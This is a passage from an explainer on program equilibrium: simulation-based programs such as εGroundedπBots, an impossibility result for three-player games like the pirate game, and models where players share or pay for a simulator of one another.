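An agreement can pass the test and still fail. In the pirate game, a player gains 4 by defecting, and each of the other two can take away 10 by defecting, so the total is 4 − 10 − 10 = −16. Small probabilities of defection are therefore easy to deter, and the agreement fails only because of larger ones.

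### Why separable payoffs restore the folk theorem

Each program's action still has the same distribution as that player's move in the final round of the repeated game, because the program can't detect whether the others have the same random numbers. The joint distribution of the actions changes, however, because the final moves in the repeated game all follow from one history, whereas here each program's action follows from a separate history.

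If payoffs are additively separable, it doesn't matter which actions coincide, so each player's average payoff is again ε times the average total in the repeated game. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem for such games: uncorrelated εGroundedπBots can reach any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and strictly individually rational. Shared randomness adds no new payoffs in these games, so uncorrelated programs can reach everything the correlated ones can.

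The pirates' payoffs are not separable. Two lawyers cost a defecting pirate 5 gold pieces but a cooperating pirate only 1, and a single lawyer costs neither anything. The punishment therefore works well only if both lawyers appear in the same game as the defection.

The game with targeted punishment, where player 1 can move 3 between players 2 and 3, does have separable payoffs. Programs limited to one simulation per call failed there because player 1 couldn't tell who had defected first. With a full history, Cooper and colleagues can use these policies:

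- Player 1 cooperates if nobody has defected, and otherwise punishes whoever defected first.
- Players 2 and 3 cooperate if nobody has defected, and otherwise defect.

As before, player 1 has nothing to gain by deviating. If player 2 defects with probability $q$, that brings in an extra $5q$. Players 1 and 3 each detect a defection with probability at least $q(1-ε)$, and each then takes 3 from player 2. Player 2's overall gain is therefore at most

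$$5q - (3+3)\,q(1-ε) = q(6ε - 1),$$

which is negative if ε is below 1/6. The same calculation applies to player 3.

At ε = 0.1, player 2 earns 5.6 by always defecting, compared with 6 for cooperating. Using the number after the low one to decide whether to defect doesn't help. If player 2 defects half the time this way, players 1 and 3 each punish in 45% of games, and player 2 averages 6 + 2.5 − 2.7 = 5.8. Players 1 and 3 often punish in different games, and often when player 2 has cooperated, but each punishment lowers player 2's payoff by the full 3.

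The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 is also separable, so the players can agree that player 1 cooperates 60% of the time and player 2 always cooperates. Oesterheld's original program can't support this outcome for player 2. The programs don't need shared random numbers, because player 2's program supplies its own when it simulates player 1's program and can therefore check whether the agreement allows each simulated defection. The limits on ε are the same as with a shared sequence.

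### A trust game with a mixing player

The uncorrelated programs also improve on the original in some two-player games without separable payoffs. Cooper and colleagues show this with a milder trust game. If player 1 sends the money, player 2 can be greedy, which means keeping 4 and returning 2, or charitable, which means keeping 2 and returning 4:

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is charitable |
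|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the players want player 1 to always send and player 2 to be greedy about half the time, so that each earns about 3. The original εGroundedπBot can't enforce this, because its myopic policy would also punish the greed the players agreed on.

An uncorrelated εGroundedπBot also has access to the round number, so the players can use a schedule. Player 2's policy is charitable in odd rounds and greedy in even ones. Player 1's policy is to send the money unless the last simulated round was odd and player 2 was greedy in it.

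The real round is odd with probability $1/(2-ε)$, slightly more than half, because the schedule starts with an odd round. At ε = 0.1, this is about 53%. Player 1 averages 3.05, just above the 3 it would get by keeping the money, and player 2 averages 2.95.

If player 2 is greedy every time, player 1's program keeps the money whenever its last simulated round is odd, which happens in 47% of games. Player 2 then averages only 2.11. Less frequent greed doesn't pay either. Suppose player 2 is greedy in an extra share $x$ of games, all on time steps where the schedule requires charity. This adds $2x$ to player 2's average when player 1 sends the money, but player 1 keeps it with probability $0.9x$. Player 2 earns about

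$$(1 - 0.9x)(2.95 + 2x),$$

which falls as $x$ rises. The same calculation shows that the two programs are in equilibrium for any ε up to about 0.29.

These programs can't support the simpler agreement where player 2 is always charitable, for payoffs of 4 and 2. Player 2 would gain 2 by being greedy, and a charitable player 2 loses 2 if player 1 keeps the money, so the test for small deviations gives exactly zero, which meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. At ε = 0.1, if player 2 is greedy in 5% of games, player 1 keeps the money in only 4.5%, and player 2 averages $0.955 \times 2.1 \approx 2.006$, slightly more than the 2 from always being charitable. A smaller ε shrinks this gain but never removes it. In the mixed agreement, the same punishment is strong enough because player 2 expects almost 3 when player 1 sends the money and so has more to lose.

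## What simulation alone cannot achieve without shared randomness

In the milder trust game, the agreement where player 2 is always charitable fails for uncorrelated εGroundedπBots only because player 1's program acts without simulating in a fraction ε of games. A different pair of programs avoids this. Suppose player 2 submits a program that ignores its opponent and is always charitable. That program always halts, so player 1's program can simulate it in every game, without grounding, and send the money only if the simulation is charitable. If player 2 switches to a program that is greedy in 5% of games, player 1 keeps the money in 5% of games, instead of the 4.5% with grounding. Player 2 then averages $0.95 \times 2.1 = 1.995$, slightly less than the 2 from always being charitable.

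Simulation can therefore achieve outcomes that εGroundedπBots cannot. Cooper and colleagues then ask what programs of any design can achieve if they use each other's code only by running it and share no random numbers.

### Programs that only run other programs

Cooper and colleagues call a program *simulationist* if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and runs them only against submitted programs or simulationist programs. It may choose any random numbers for its simulations, and it may simulate itself.

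This definition is recursive, and its base case is programs that run nothing, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot. A program that runs its opponent against DefectBot therefore qualifies, and so does one that runs its opponent against that program. εGroundedFairBot and the εGroundedπBots qualify because they pass on only submitted programs. CliqueBot and DUPOC don't qualify, because they read the opponent's code.

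A simpler definition would allow a program to run its opponent against anything. But it could then find out how the opponent is written without reading a single character. Suppose EvenBot cooperates if its opponent's code has an even number of characters and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1's program runs player 2's εGroundedFairBot against EvenBot:

1. Player 2's program usually runs EvenBot with its own code as input.
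2. EvenBot counts the characters in player 2's program and cooperates or defects accordingly.
3. Player 2's program copies that action, and player 1's program sees it.

With ε = 0.1, player 2's program always cooperates in this simulation if its length is even, and defects 90% of the time if its length is odd. Adding a space to the program could therefore change how player 1 treats player 2, which is the problem simulation was meant to solve.

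The versions with and without the space behave differently against EvenBot. With three players, however, information about a program's code can leak even when the versions always behave the same. Suppose player 3 submits DefectBot, and let SameBot be a program that cooperates only if its two opponents have identical code. Player 2's program runs its first opponent against its second opponent and a stored copy of DefectBot, then copies the first opponent's action. Player 1's program runs player 2's program with SameBot as the first opponent and player 3's program as the second. SameBot then compares player 3's program with the stored copy, and player 1's program gets the result from the output of player 2's program. If player 3's DefectBot contains an extra space, player 1's program can therefore treat it differently, although both versions defect against everyone.

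Oesterheld tells Filan that without the recursive condition, one can "smuggle this non-behaviorism back in" through the choice of opponents. The condition excludes EvenBot and SameBot because both read code.

### Simulating an opponent twice

In the harsher trust game, where a greedy player 2 takes all 6 instead of returning 4, a simulationist program can gain a lot by taking more than one sample. With a single sample, player 2 benefits from being greedy occasionally, even if player 1's program never acts without simulating first.

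Cooper and colleagues' solution is for player 2 to submit a program that is always fair, and for player 1 to submit one that simulates player 2 twice:

```
TwoSampleBot(opponent):
    run opponent on the odd entries of my random sequence
    run opponent on the even entries
    if it was fair both times: send
    otherwise: keep
```

If player 2's program is greedy with probability $g$, player 1 sends the money with probability $(1-g)^2$. Player 2 then averages

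$$(1-g)^2(2+4g) = 2 - 2g^2(3-2g),$$

which is below 2 for every positive $g$:

| Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 earns with one sample | Player 2 earns with two samples |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 |
| 10% of the time | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| 25% of the time | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 50% of the time | 2 | 1 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 already gets 4, the most the game offers, so neither player gains by changing programs.

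For small $g$, greed raises player 2's payoff by $4g$ and each sample lowers it by about $2g$, so two samples are just enough to offset the gain. More samples make the punishment much stronger. With 100 samples, a player 2 who was greedy in 1% of games would average only 0.75.

The rounds an εGroundedπBot simulates don't work as separate samples, because player 2's program can make the same choice in all of them. TwoSampleBot gives its two simulations entirely different random numbers, so player 2 can't make the results agree.

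TwoSampleBot halts because player 2's program runs no simulations. If both programs started two simulations per call, the number of calls would multiply. The one-sided arrangement works in this game because player 1 has no incentive to deviate, so player 2 doesn't need to check what player 1 does. Oesterheld tells Filan that a player who does all the simulating could run the opponent 10,000 times, whereas εGroundedπBots all have to do roughly the same thing.

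### Threats to run forever

Cooper and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to simulationist programs in general, but they first have to exclude equilibria that rely on programs failing to halt. Suppose each pirate's program loops forever if it sees another pirate defect in a simulation. If one pirate switched to DefectBot, the game would sometimes never end, so its payoffs would be undefined. The definition of equilibrium doesn't cover deviations to programs that don't halt against the others, and mutual cooperation would count as an equilibrium only because switching to DefectBot is such a deviation. Looping forever in this way could also support payoffs below a player's minimax payoff.

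The theorem therefore requires that the programs halt with probability 1, even if one player switches to any other program that halts wherever the original did. This means the actions a program returns must not determine whether the others halt. εGroundedπBots meet this requirement because the number of rounds they simulate depends only on their random numbers.

### The time step in every simulationist program

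An εGroundedπBot explicitly computes its time step. Cooper and colleagues show that other simulationist programs also have a time step, though they may not compute it. For a given random sequence, a program's time step is the depth of its nested simulations when it faces the other submitted programs. It is 0 if the program simulates nothing, 1 if it simulates only programs that simulate nothing, and so on. In the harsher trust game, player 2's program is always on time step 0 and TwoSampleBot is always on time step 1.

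A program on time step 5 can simulate the submitted programs playing each other only on time steps 0 to 4, because a deeper simulation would raise its own time step. This gives each player a way to deviate that some of the others will miss. The player picks a time step $t_0$ and submits a program that does the following:

1. It runs the original program and measures how deep the simulations go.
2. If the depth is below $t_0$, it takes the original program's action.
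3. If the depth is $t_0$ or more, it takes some other action.

Another player's program on time step $t_0$ or earlier can observe only cases where the new program acts exactly like the original. It can't detect the change from the code either, since simulationist programs never read code. Only programs on time step $t_0 + 1$ or later can respond to the change.

Let $P_i(t)$ be the probability that player $i$'s program is on time step $t$ or later. Suppose the players agree on fixed actions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that give player $i$ a payoff of $v_i$. If simulationist programs can support this agreement, there must be distributions of time steps such that, for every player $i$, $v_i$ is at least

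$$\max_{t_0,\,d}\; \min_{s}\; u_i\Big(\big(1-P_i(t_0)\big)c_i + P_i(t_0)\,d,\;\; \big((1-P_j(t_0+1))\,c_j + P_j(t_0+1)\,s_j\big)_{j \ne i}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the deviation and $s_j$ is player $j$'s punishment. A similar condition covers agreements on random actions, which may then vary between time steps.

The formula resembles the one for uncorrelated εGroundedπBots, where the others punish with the same probability $q$ as the player deviates. Here the two probabilities can differ, since each player may have a different distribution of time steps. The condition also lets the punishers choose the best response to the exact deviation, although a real program can base its response on only a limited number of sampled actions. Simulationist programs therefore cannot achieve any agreement that fails the condition, and they may be unable to achieve some that satisfy it.

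### Why the pirates cannot all cooperate

Suppose three simulationist programs always cooperate with each other in the pirate game, so that each pirate gets 10. Let $t_0$ be the last time step that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Such a step exists because the program always reaches time step 0 and its simulations always end. Now let pirate 1 defect from time step $t_0$ on, and let $p$ be the total probability that it defects.

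Defecting in response can't deter pirate 1. Even if both others always defected, pirate 1 would get 14 whenever defecting, and so would average at least $\tfrac34 \times 14 = 10.5$. Mixing defection with hiring lawyers deters pirate 1 no better than the more effective of the two does alone, so the others have to hire lawyers.

Lawyers work only in pairs. Let $d$ be the probability that pirate 2's program is on time step $t_0 + 1$ or later and can therefore detect the defection. Assume, in the punishers' favour, that pirate 3 always hires a lawyer. Pirate 1 then gets 9 with probability $d$. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 for defecting and 10 for cooperating, so the overall gain is

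$$4p(1-d) - d.$$

To deter pirate 1, this must be zero or negative, which means

$$d \ge \frac{4p}{4p+1}.$$

The right-hand side equals 3/4 at $p = 3/4$ and increases with $p$, so pirate 2's program must reach time step $t_0 + 1$ with probability at least 3/4.

But then pirate 2 could defect from time step $t_0 + 1$ on. By the same argument, pirate 1's program would have to reach time step $t_0 + 2$ with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of $t_0$ as the last time step it reaches with at least that probability.

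Each pirate has to look one step further than the other with probability at least 3/4. If pirate 1 always defects, pirate 2 has to detect it with probability 80%. If pirate 2 defects 80% of the time, pirate 1 has to detect it with probability 76.2%, and the next two requirements are 75.3% and 75.1%. Programs that halt can't meet these requirements at every time step.

For example, suppose all three programs have geometric time steps with ε = 0.01. Pirate 1's program reaches time step 28 with probability 75.5%, and each of the others reaches time step 29 with probability 74.7%. Pirate 2 would need a probability of 75.1% even if pirate 3 always hired a lawyer. If both hire lawyers only when they can detect the defection, pirate 1 gets about 10.78 on average.

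The result rules out payoffs of 10 each, because every outcome except mutual cooperation gives the pirates less than 30 in total. These payoffs are feasible and individually rational, so Tennenholtz's programs can reach them by comparing texts, without shared random numbers. Correlated εGroundedπBots can reach them by simulation with shared random numbers. Simulationist programs without shared random numbers can't reach them, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem does not hold for such programs.

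### Two-player games

With two players, the others never have to coordinate a punishment, and the theorem rules out much less. Cooper and colleagues consider agreements that are strictly individually rational and *strictly Pareto optimal*, meaning that any other pair of strategies leaves at least one player worse off. They add a version of this requirement for rare deviations, where the two players hardly ever deviate in the same game. For any other strategies $s_1$ and $s_2$, at least one player $i$ must lose overall when the effects of the two deviations are added up:

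$$\big[u_i(s_1, c_2) - v_i\big] + \big[u_i(c_1, s_2) - v_i\big] < 0.$$

(The published definition subtracts $v_i$ only once. This makes no difference in the proof, which sets the agreed payoffs to zero.)

For every such agreement, they construct distributions of time steps that satisfy the theorem's condition. They do this by following the chain of requirements from the pirate example. If player 1 deviates with probability $p$, player 2 has to detect it with some minimum probability. If player 2 deviates with that probability, player 1 has to detect it with another minimum probability. Under these assumptions, this second minimum is always smaller than $p$ by enough for the requirements to shrink towards zero.

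In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for example, defecting with probability $p$ raises a player's payoff by $p$, and each detection lowers it by 3. The opponent therefore needs to detect the defection with a probability of only $p/3$. Each time step can be a third as likely to be reached as the one before, which gives the familiar limit of ε = 2/3.

Programs exist for the prisoner's dilemma and for the harsher trust game, but whether they exist for every agreement that passes the test is an open question.

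### A government and its taxpayers

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can use the same geometric distribution. Cooper and colleagues give an example where geometric time steps can't work, even if each player has a different ε. A government chooses between liberal democracy and dictatorship, and 99 citizens each choose whether to pay taxes or evade them:

| | Liberal democracy | Dictatorship |
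|---|---|---|
| **Government, if nobody evades** | 0 | 1 |
| **Government, if 1 to 98 citizens evade** | −10 | 1 |
| **Government, if all 99 evade** | −100 | −100 |
| **Citizen who pays** | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Citizen who evades** | 1 | −10 |

A few evaders don't harm a dictatorship, because their neighbours report them and it collects fines, but it falls if everyone evades. Suppose the players agree on a liberal democracy where everyone pays.

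A citizen who evades with a small probability $p$ gains about $p$. The only punishment is dictatorship, which lowers a paying citizen's payoff by just 0.1. To deter rare evasion, the government must therefore detect it with probability about $10p$. So the government's program must be much more likely than any citizen's to reach late time steps. With geometric time steps, this requires the government to have a smaller ε than every citizen, which also makes its program more likely to reach early time steps.

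The citizens therefore cannot deter the government. Suppose the government becomes a dictatorship from the last time step that it reaches with probability at least 93%. Each citizen then detects this with probability below 93%, and all 99 detect it in fewer than 0.08% of games. If only some of them evade, the government loses 10 when it is still liberal, which happens in at most 7% of games. On average, the government gains at least 0.93 from dictatorship and loses at most 0.7 from partial evasion and at most 0.08 from the risk of being overthrown, for a net gain of at least 0.15.

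The citizens need to look further than the government on early time steps, and the government needs to look further on late ones. Cooper and colleagues give distributions that do this:

| Chance of reaching at least | Government | Each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Time step 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Time step 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Time step 2 | 19.8% | 1% |
| Time step 3 | 19.6% | 0.99% |

After that, all the probabilities fall by 1% per time step. If the government is always a dictatorship, every citizen detects it and the government falls. A government that becomes a dictatorship only from time step 1 does so in 20% of games, and each citizen detects this in 1% of games. At least one of the 99 citizens then evades in 63% of games, usually while the government is liberal, and the government averages about −4.8.

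Citizens can't gain either. One who always evades from time step 1 on faces a dictatorship in 19.8% of games and averages about −1.2. One who evades only from time step 2 on does so in 1% of games, while the government responds in 19.6%, for an average of about −0.03. (The published calculation charges 100 instead of 10 for evading under a dictatorship, but the conclusion is the same.)

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the agreement, although no one has shown that actual programs can support it.

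### A program that takes repeated samples

Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might reach more of these agreements. It gives each player a separate distribution of time steps and takes several samples of what each player would do on a given time step.

The program reads its time step from the first number in its random sequence. With the distributions above, the government is on time step 0 if that number is below 0.8, on time step 1 if it is between 0.8 and 0.802, and so on. Another program can simulate the government on time step 1 by supplying a first number such as 0.801 and filling the rest of the sequence with its own random numbers. It can repeat this with new random numbers to get another independent sample. The calls still end, because a program on time step $t$ simulates the others only on time steps below $t$.

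The program samples early time steps many times and each later time step only once. Players can deviate often in the early steps, so the program needs a good estimate of how often they do. The hope is that later deviations are so rare that the others can respond with the action that would hurt the deviating player most if everyone else kept to the agreement.

It also has to avoid punishing a player who is only punishing someone else. For each sample, it works out which simulations the agreed program would have run, runs them, and checks whether the player's action matches what the agreed program would have done given the results. This could take a lot of computation, since every simulated program takes its own samples. With ten samples per time step and five early time steps, there can be 100,000 different random sequences at the deepest level, so storing results helps much less than it does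 for εGroundedπBots.

Cooper and colleagues conjecture a link between these programs and a game where each player sees samples of the others' behaviour on earlier time steps and then chooses a strategy. The published statement breaks off before its conclusion, but the natural reading is that the programs can sustain any payoffs possible in an equilibrium of that game. Proving this would still leave a gap between the conjecture and the impossibility theorem, because players in the conjecture see only samples, while players in the theorem know the exact probabilities. Nobody knows how many agreements fall in that gap.

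When Filan asked in 2026 what was left to do, Oesterheld mentioned the two-player question and said that the paper still had "somewhat small holes to fill in". No later result appears to have filled them. Recent work has tended to focus on proof-based programs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results on these programs with the proof assistant Lean 4, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces cooperation between programs through Löb's theorem. Oesterheld expects that proof-based programs with shared random numbers could achieve a full folk theorem, probably by combining proofs with grounding, but he knows of no paper that proves this.

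## Games with a built-in or paid simulator

The programs discussed so far have to run their own simulations, and doing so doesn't reduce their payoffs. In other models, the rules of the game provide a simulator that either all players share or a player can pay to use.

### Watching a simulation together

Kovarik and colleagues propose a device that runs the players' whole interaction in advance and shows them the result before they choose their real actions. Only the real actions affect payoffs.

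A single simulation doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have watched one know that they are in the real game and that nobody will react to what they do, so both defect. The device therefore has to offer the simulated players a simulation too, and so on. To end the chain, it refuses each request with a small probability ε, and the players then have to act without seeing anything. If it refuses the third request, for example, the game goes like this:

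1. The innermost pair acts without any information.
2. The middle pair sees what the innermost pair did, and acts.
3. The real pair sees what both other pairs did, acts, and receives the payoffs.

This is a repeated game in which the innermost pair plays the first round and only the last round counts. As before, counting only the last round doesn't change the equilibria, so the same folk theorem holds for the device as for the correlated εGroundedπBots. Cooper and colleagues describe those programs as, very roughly, a version of this device that needs no central operator.

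Suppose two players use grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and ε = 0.1. A player who has just watched three rounds of cooperation might be in the real game or in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues show that the probability of being in the real game is ε, however many rounds the player has seen. With probability 0.1, defecting therefore gains the player 1. With probability 0.9, another pair is watching, so the real players will both defect and get 1 instead of 3. The expected change is

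$$0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -1.7,$$

so the player cooperates. Philosophers disagree about how people should assign probabilities when they may be one of several copies of themselves. Most of the competing rules agree here, because at most one pair in each run sees exactly three rounds.

Grim trigger can also enforce unfair agreements. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which one player must accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. At ε = 0.01, this happens in about 10.5% of games, and the average payoff is 3.10 for the exploiting player and 2.69 for the exploited one.

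They expect the device to improve outcomes in practice, because players would have to agree to use it and would do so only if they expected to gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, this condition rules out none of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows, since players get exactly their minimax payoff of 1 without the device. In other games it can rule some out. If the three pirates would otherwise all hire lawyers and get 9 each, pirate 3 would refuse any arrangement that gave them less than 9, although their minimax payoff is 0.

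The device works only if players can't tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this is easy to ensure. Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does, and authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives Cecile a program that takes a list of past donations and returns an amount. The programs receive only this list, so they can't detect a simulation. If they had to make the payments themselves through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing replica of the banks' systems to simulate them.

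### Programs that disclose private information

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider players who know things that the others don't. In their example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 2's army may be strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, a strong country 2 refuses the offer and they go to war, although war harms both. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack.

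Country 2 would be safe if it could disclose everything on condition that country 1 keeps to an agreed split and doesn't attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for players who can make such conditional commitments. If a player deviates, the others share their information with each other but not with the deviator, because the punishment may depend on keeping the deviator uncertain.

The commitments in the theorem recognise each other by identity, much as CliqueBot does. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton design a program based on εGroundedFairBot. A call to the program returns either an action or a decision about whether to disclose. Either kind of call may make both kinds of call to every other program, so the calls would multiply if the programs used independent random numbers.

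A shared device prevents this. It reads the *call stack*, the computer's list of calls that are waiting for one another, to find how deep each call is. It draws one random number for each depth, and every call can read the numbers for its own depth and the next. The device doesn't reveal the depth itself, so programs can't detect whether they are in a simulation.

Suppose two copies play with ε = 0.1, and the numbers for depths 1 to 4 are 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 and 0.07:

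- **Depth 3:** The disclosure calls see 0.04 and disclose at once. The action calls need to know the other player's information first, so they run disclosure calls at depth 4, which see 0.07 and also disclose at once. The action calls then play the agreed action.
- **Depth 2:** The calls find that the programs they run at depth 3 disclose and cooperate, so they do the same.
- **Depth 1:** The real programs find the same at depth 2, so both play the agreed action.

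Two low numbers in a row therefore stop all the programs together. One low number isn't always enough, because the agreed action can depend on everyone's private information, and getting that information takes another level of calls.

When the next number is low, an action call stops any disclosure call that tries to run another program, so that runs also end against other programs. As a result, the program occasionally punishes a partner that would have disclosed after checking first.

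The result is only an approximate equilibrium. If $u$ is the highest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most

$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-ε)^2} - 1\right)$$

by deviating. This is 23% of $u$ at ε = 0.1 and 2% at ε = 0.01.

Cooper and colleagues point out that the model assumes two things that ordinary programs lack. The first is the device, which ensures that the programs stop together. The second is that running a program returns its exact probability of taking each action, so one simulation of each opponent is enough to detect a player who defects 1% of the time. An ordinary program gets only one sampled action from each simulation.

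Publishing source code could also reveal the private information itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the programs read each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), let only one player simulate, and charge for it. In their main example, Alice can trust a company called Bobble, whose AI would invest her $100,000. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

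| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out. Suppose instead that she can pay 7 to simulate Bobble, the AI, and learn exactly what it will do. Always simulating is not an equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate, and Alice could save the fee by trusting it without simulating. But if she always did that, Bobble would defect.

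In the cooperative equilibrium, both players randomise. Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating. Trusting without simulating earns her an average of $0.93 \times 25 - 0.07 \times 100 = 16.25$, and simulating earns her $0.93 \times 25 - 7 = 16.25$. Bobble averages 25 from either cooperating or defecting, since defecting earns 150 in the one game out of six when Alice doesn't simulate. Both players do better than if Alice walked out, although walking out remains an equilibrium.

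If the fee falls, Bobble defects less often. With a fee of $c$, it defects $c$% of the time. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her probabilities have to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay the fee. If the fee is above 20, simulation isn't worthwhile and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle, allowing simulation for a low enough fee creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. Here, lack of trust is the only obstacle if both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium once the simulated player could publicly commit to an action first. The result does not cover some games with ties.

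In other games, simulation can do harm:

- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit.
- The simulator can also lose. Suppose player 2 would normally choose L, which lets player 1 get 2 while player 2 gets 1. If player 1 simulates, player 2 can choose R instead, and player 1's best reply then gives player 1 only 1 and player 2 gets 2.
- Both can lose if cooperation depends on a secret. Two people could earn 100 each from a joint project, but player 2 has to protect the profits with a password. If player 1 can cheaply simulate player 2's choice of password, player 2 refuses to start the project.

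Sometimes both players do best when simulation carries a moderate fee. An appendix to *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* describes a game where Bob can choose a joint project, which Alice could betray if she simulated him, or an unfair guessing game, which he would choose if she didn't. With free simulation Bob walks out, and without simulation Alice does, so both get 0. At a fee of 101, there is an equilibrium where Alice simulates a quarter of the time, Bob almost always chooses the joint project, and they earn about 100 and 75.

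### Seeing only the probabilities

Alice's simulation of Bobble also predicts the outcome of any random choice the AI makes. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) assume that simulation reveals only the probabilities. Ordinary simulation in a program game lies between the two, since it reveals one random sample. The 2025 paper leaves simulation by repeated sampling to future work.

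In its trust game, Bob submits a robot. Mutual cooperation pays 20 each, and if Alice trusts a robot that defects, she loses 100 and Bob gets 100. Simulation no longer helps:

1. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time would earn Bob more, and Alice would still trust it after simulating.
2. Bob can continue down to a robot that cooperates five times in six, where trusting earns Alice $\tfrac56 \times 20 - \tfrac16 \times 100 = 0$.
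3. Alice then has no profit left to cover the fee, so she doesn't simulate, and walks out.

More generally, suppose the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and never picks a response when another would be better for both players. Then this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both.

A safer way for Alice to trust Bob can help. Suppose partial trust gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, but gives Alice −25 and Bob 25 if it defects. Alice now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 (about 88%) of the time. Bob benefits from full trust, so he has a reason not to let the robot's cooperation fall below that rate. At that rate, Alice still averages 5.9.

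With a simulation fee of 2, there is an equilibrium where Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates in 31% of games and trusts partially without simulating in the rest. Her average payoff is 3.4 and Bob's is 17.2.

Seeing only probabilities can even be an advantage. In the password example, a randomly generated password stays secret, so the joint project can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues also find that this kind of simulation can help when players must both trust each other and coordinate on one of several projects.

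No simple rule is likely to cover every case, because determining whether simulation creates an equilibrium better than all the existing ones is *NP-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and researchers generally expect that no algorithm solves all such problems quickly. The result holds whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them, or for their combined payoff. The 2023 paper has a similar hardness result for simulation that predicts the exact action. In games without ties, however, all the equilibria are easy to find if the fee is low enough.

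### When both players have to pay

Research on program equilibrium almost always assumes that running a simulation doesn't reduce a player's payoff. The 2023 paper mentions one exception, a 2009 paper by Lance Fortnow that discounts payoffs for computing time. Even a tiny deduction for simulating changes the results for programs that copy each other.

Suppose each simulated call reduces a player's payoff by $c$ in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With ε = 0.1, two copies of εGroundedFairBot make 9 simulated calls per run on average, so each player earns $3 - 9c$. A player who switches to CooperateBot makes no simulated calls and earns 3. CooperateBot is therefore the best reply for any positive $c$, and two copies of εGroundedFairBot are no longer in equilibrium. Two CooperateBots aren't in equilibrium either, because DefectBot would earn 4 against CooperateBot.

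A player can also save money by gradually raising its own ε. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 while the other player stays at 0.1 reduces the average number of calls from 9 to 1.7, and both programs still always cooperate.

εGroundedFairBot's main strength is that it treats opponents the same if they act the same. This also causes its weakness, because it doesn't react when its opponent stops checking. CliqueBot compares program texts, so it does react. If the comparison reduces a player's payoff by $d$, two CliqueBots get $3 - d$ each, and a player who switches to another program gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots therefore remain in equilibrium as long as $d$ is at most 2.

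A mixture of programs can survive the cost if it includes one that exploits CooperateBot. The argument is simplest for proof-based programs. Before costs, the program in each row earns:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DUPOC | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **DUPOC** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose DUPOC costs $k$ to run and PrudentBot costs $2k$, because it looks for two proofs. Let $a$ be the share of CooperateBots among the opponents and $p$ the share of PrudentBots, with DUPOC making up the rest. The average earnings are then:

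- CooperateBot: $3 - 3p$
- DUPOC: $3 - k$
- PrudentBot: $3 + a - 2k$

These are equal when $p = k/3$ and $a = k$. If $k$ is 0.03, for example, the mixture contains 3% CooperateBots, 1% PrudentBots and 96% DUPOCs. Each of these programs earns 2.97, while DefectBot would earn 1.09. If both players choose their programs at random in these proportions, neither can gain by choosing any of the four programs instead. They both cooperate in 99.94% of games.

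Each of the three programs limits the others. With fewer PrudentBots, CooperateBot would be the best choice, and with more CooperateBots, PrudentBot would be. In the game above, if there were no PrudentBots, any cost would make CooperateBot strictly better than DUPOC. PrudentBot isn't needed when analysis is free. Duclaux and colleagues list the equilibria for a fixed set of programs in that case, and find fully cooperative ones that combine DUPOC with CooperateBot and a program called TitForTatBot.

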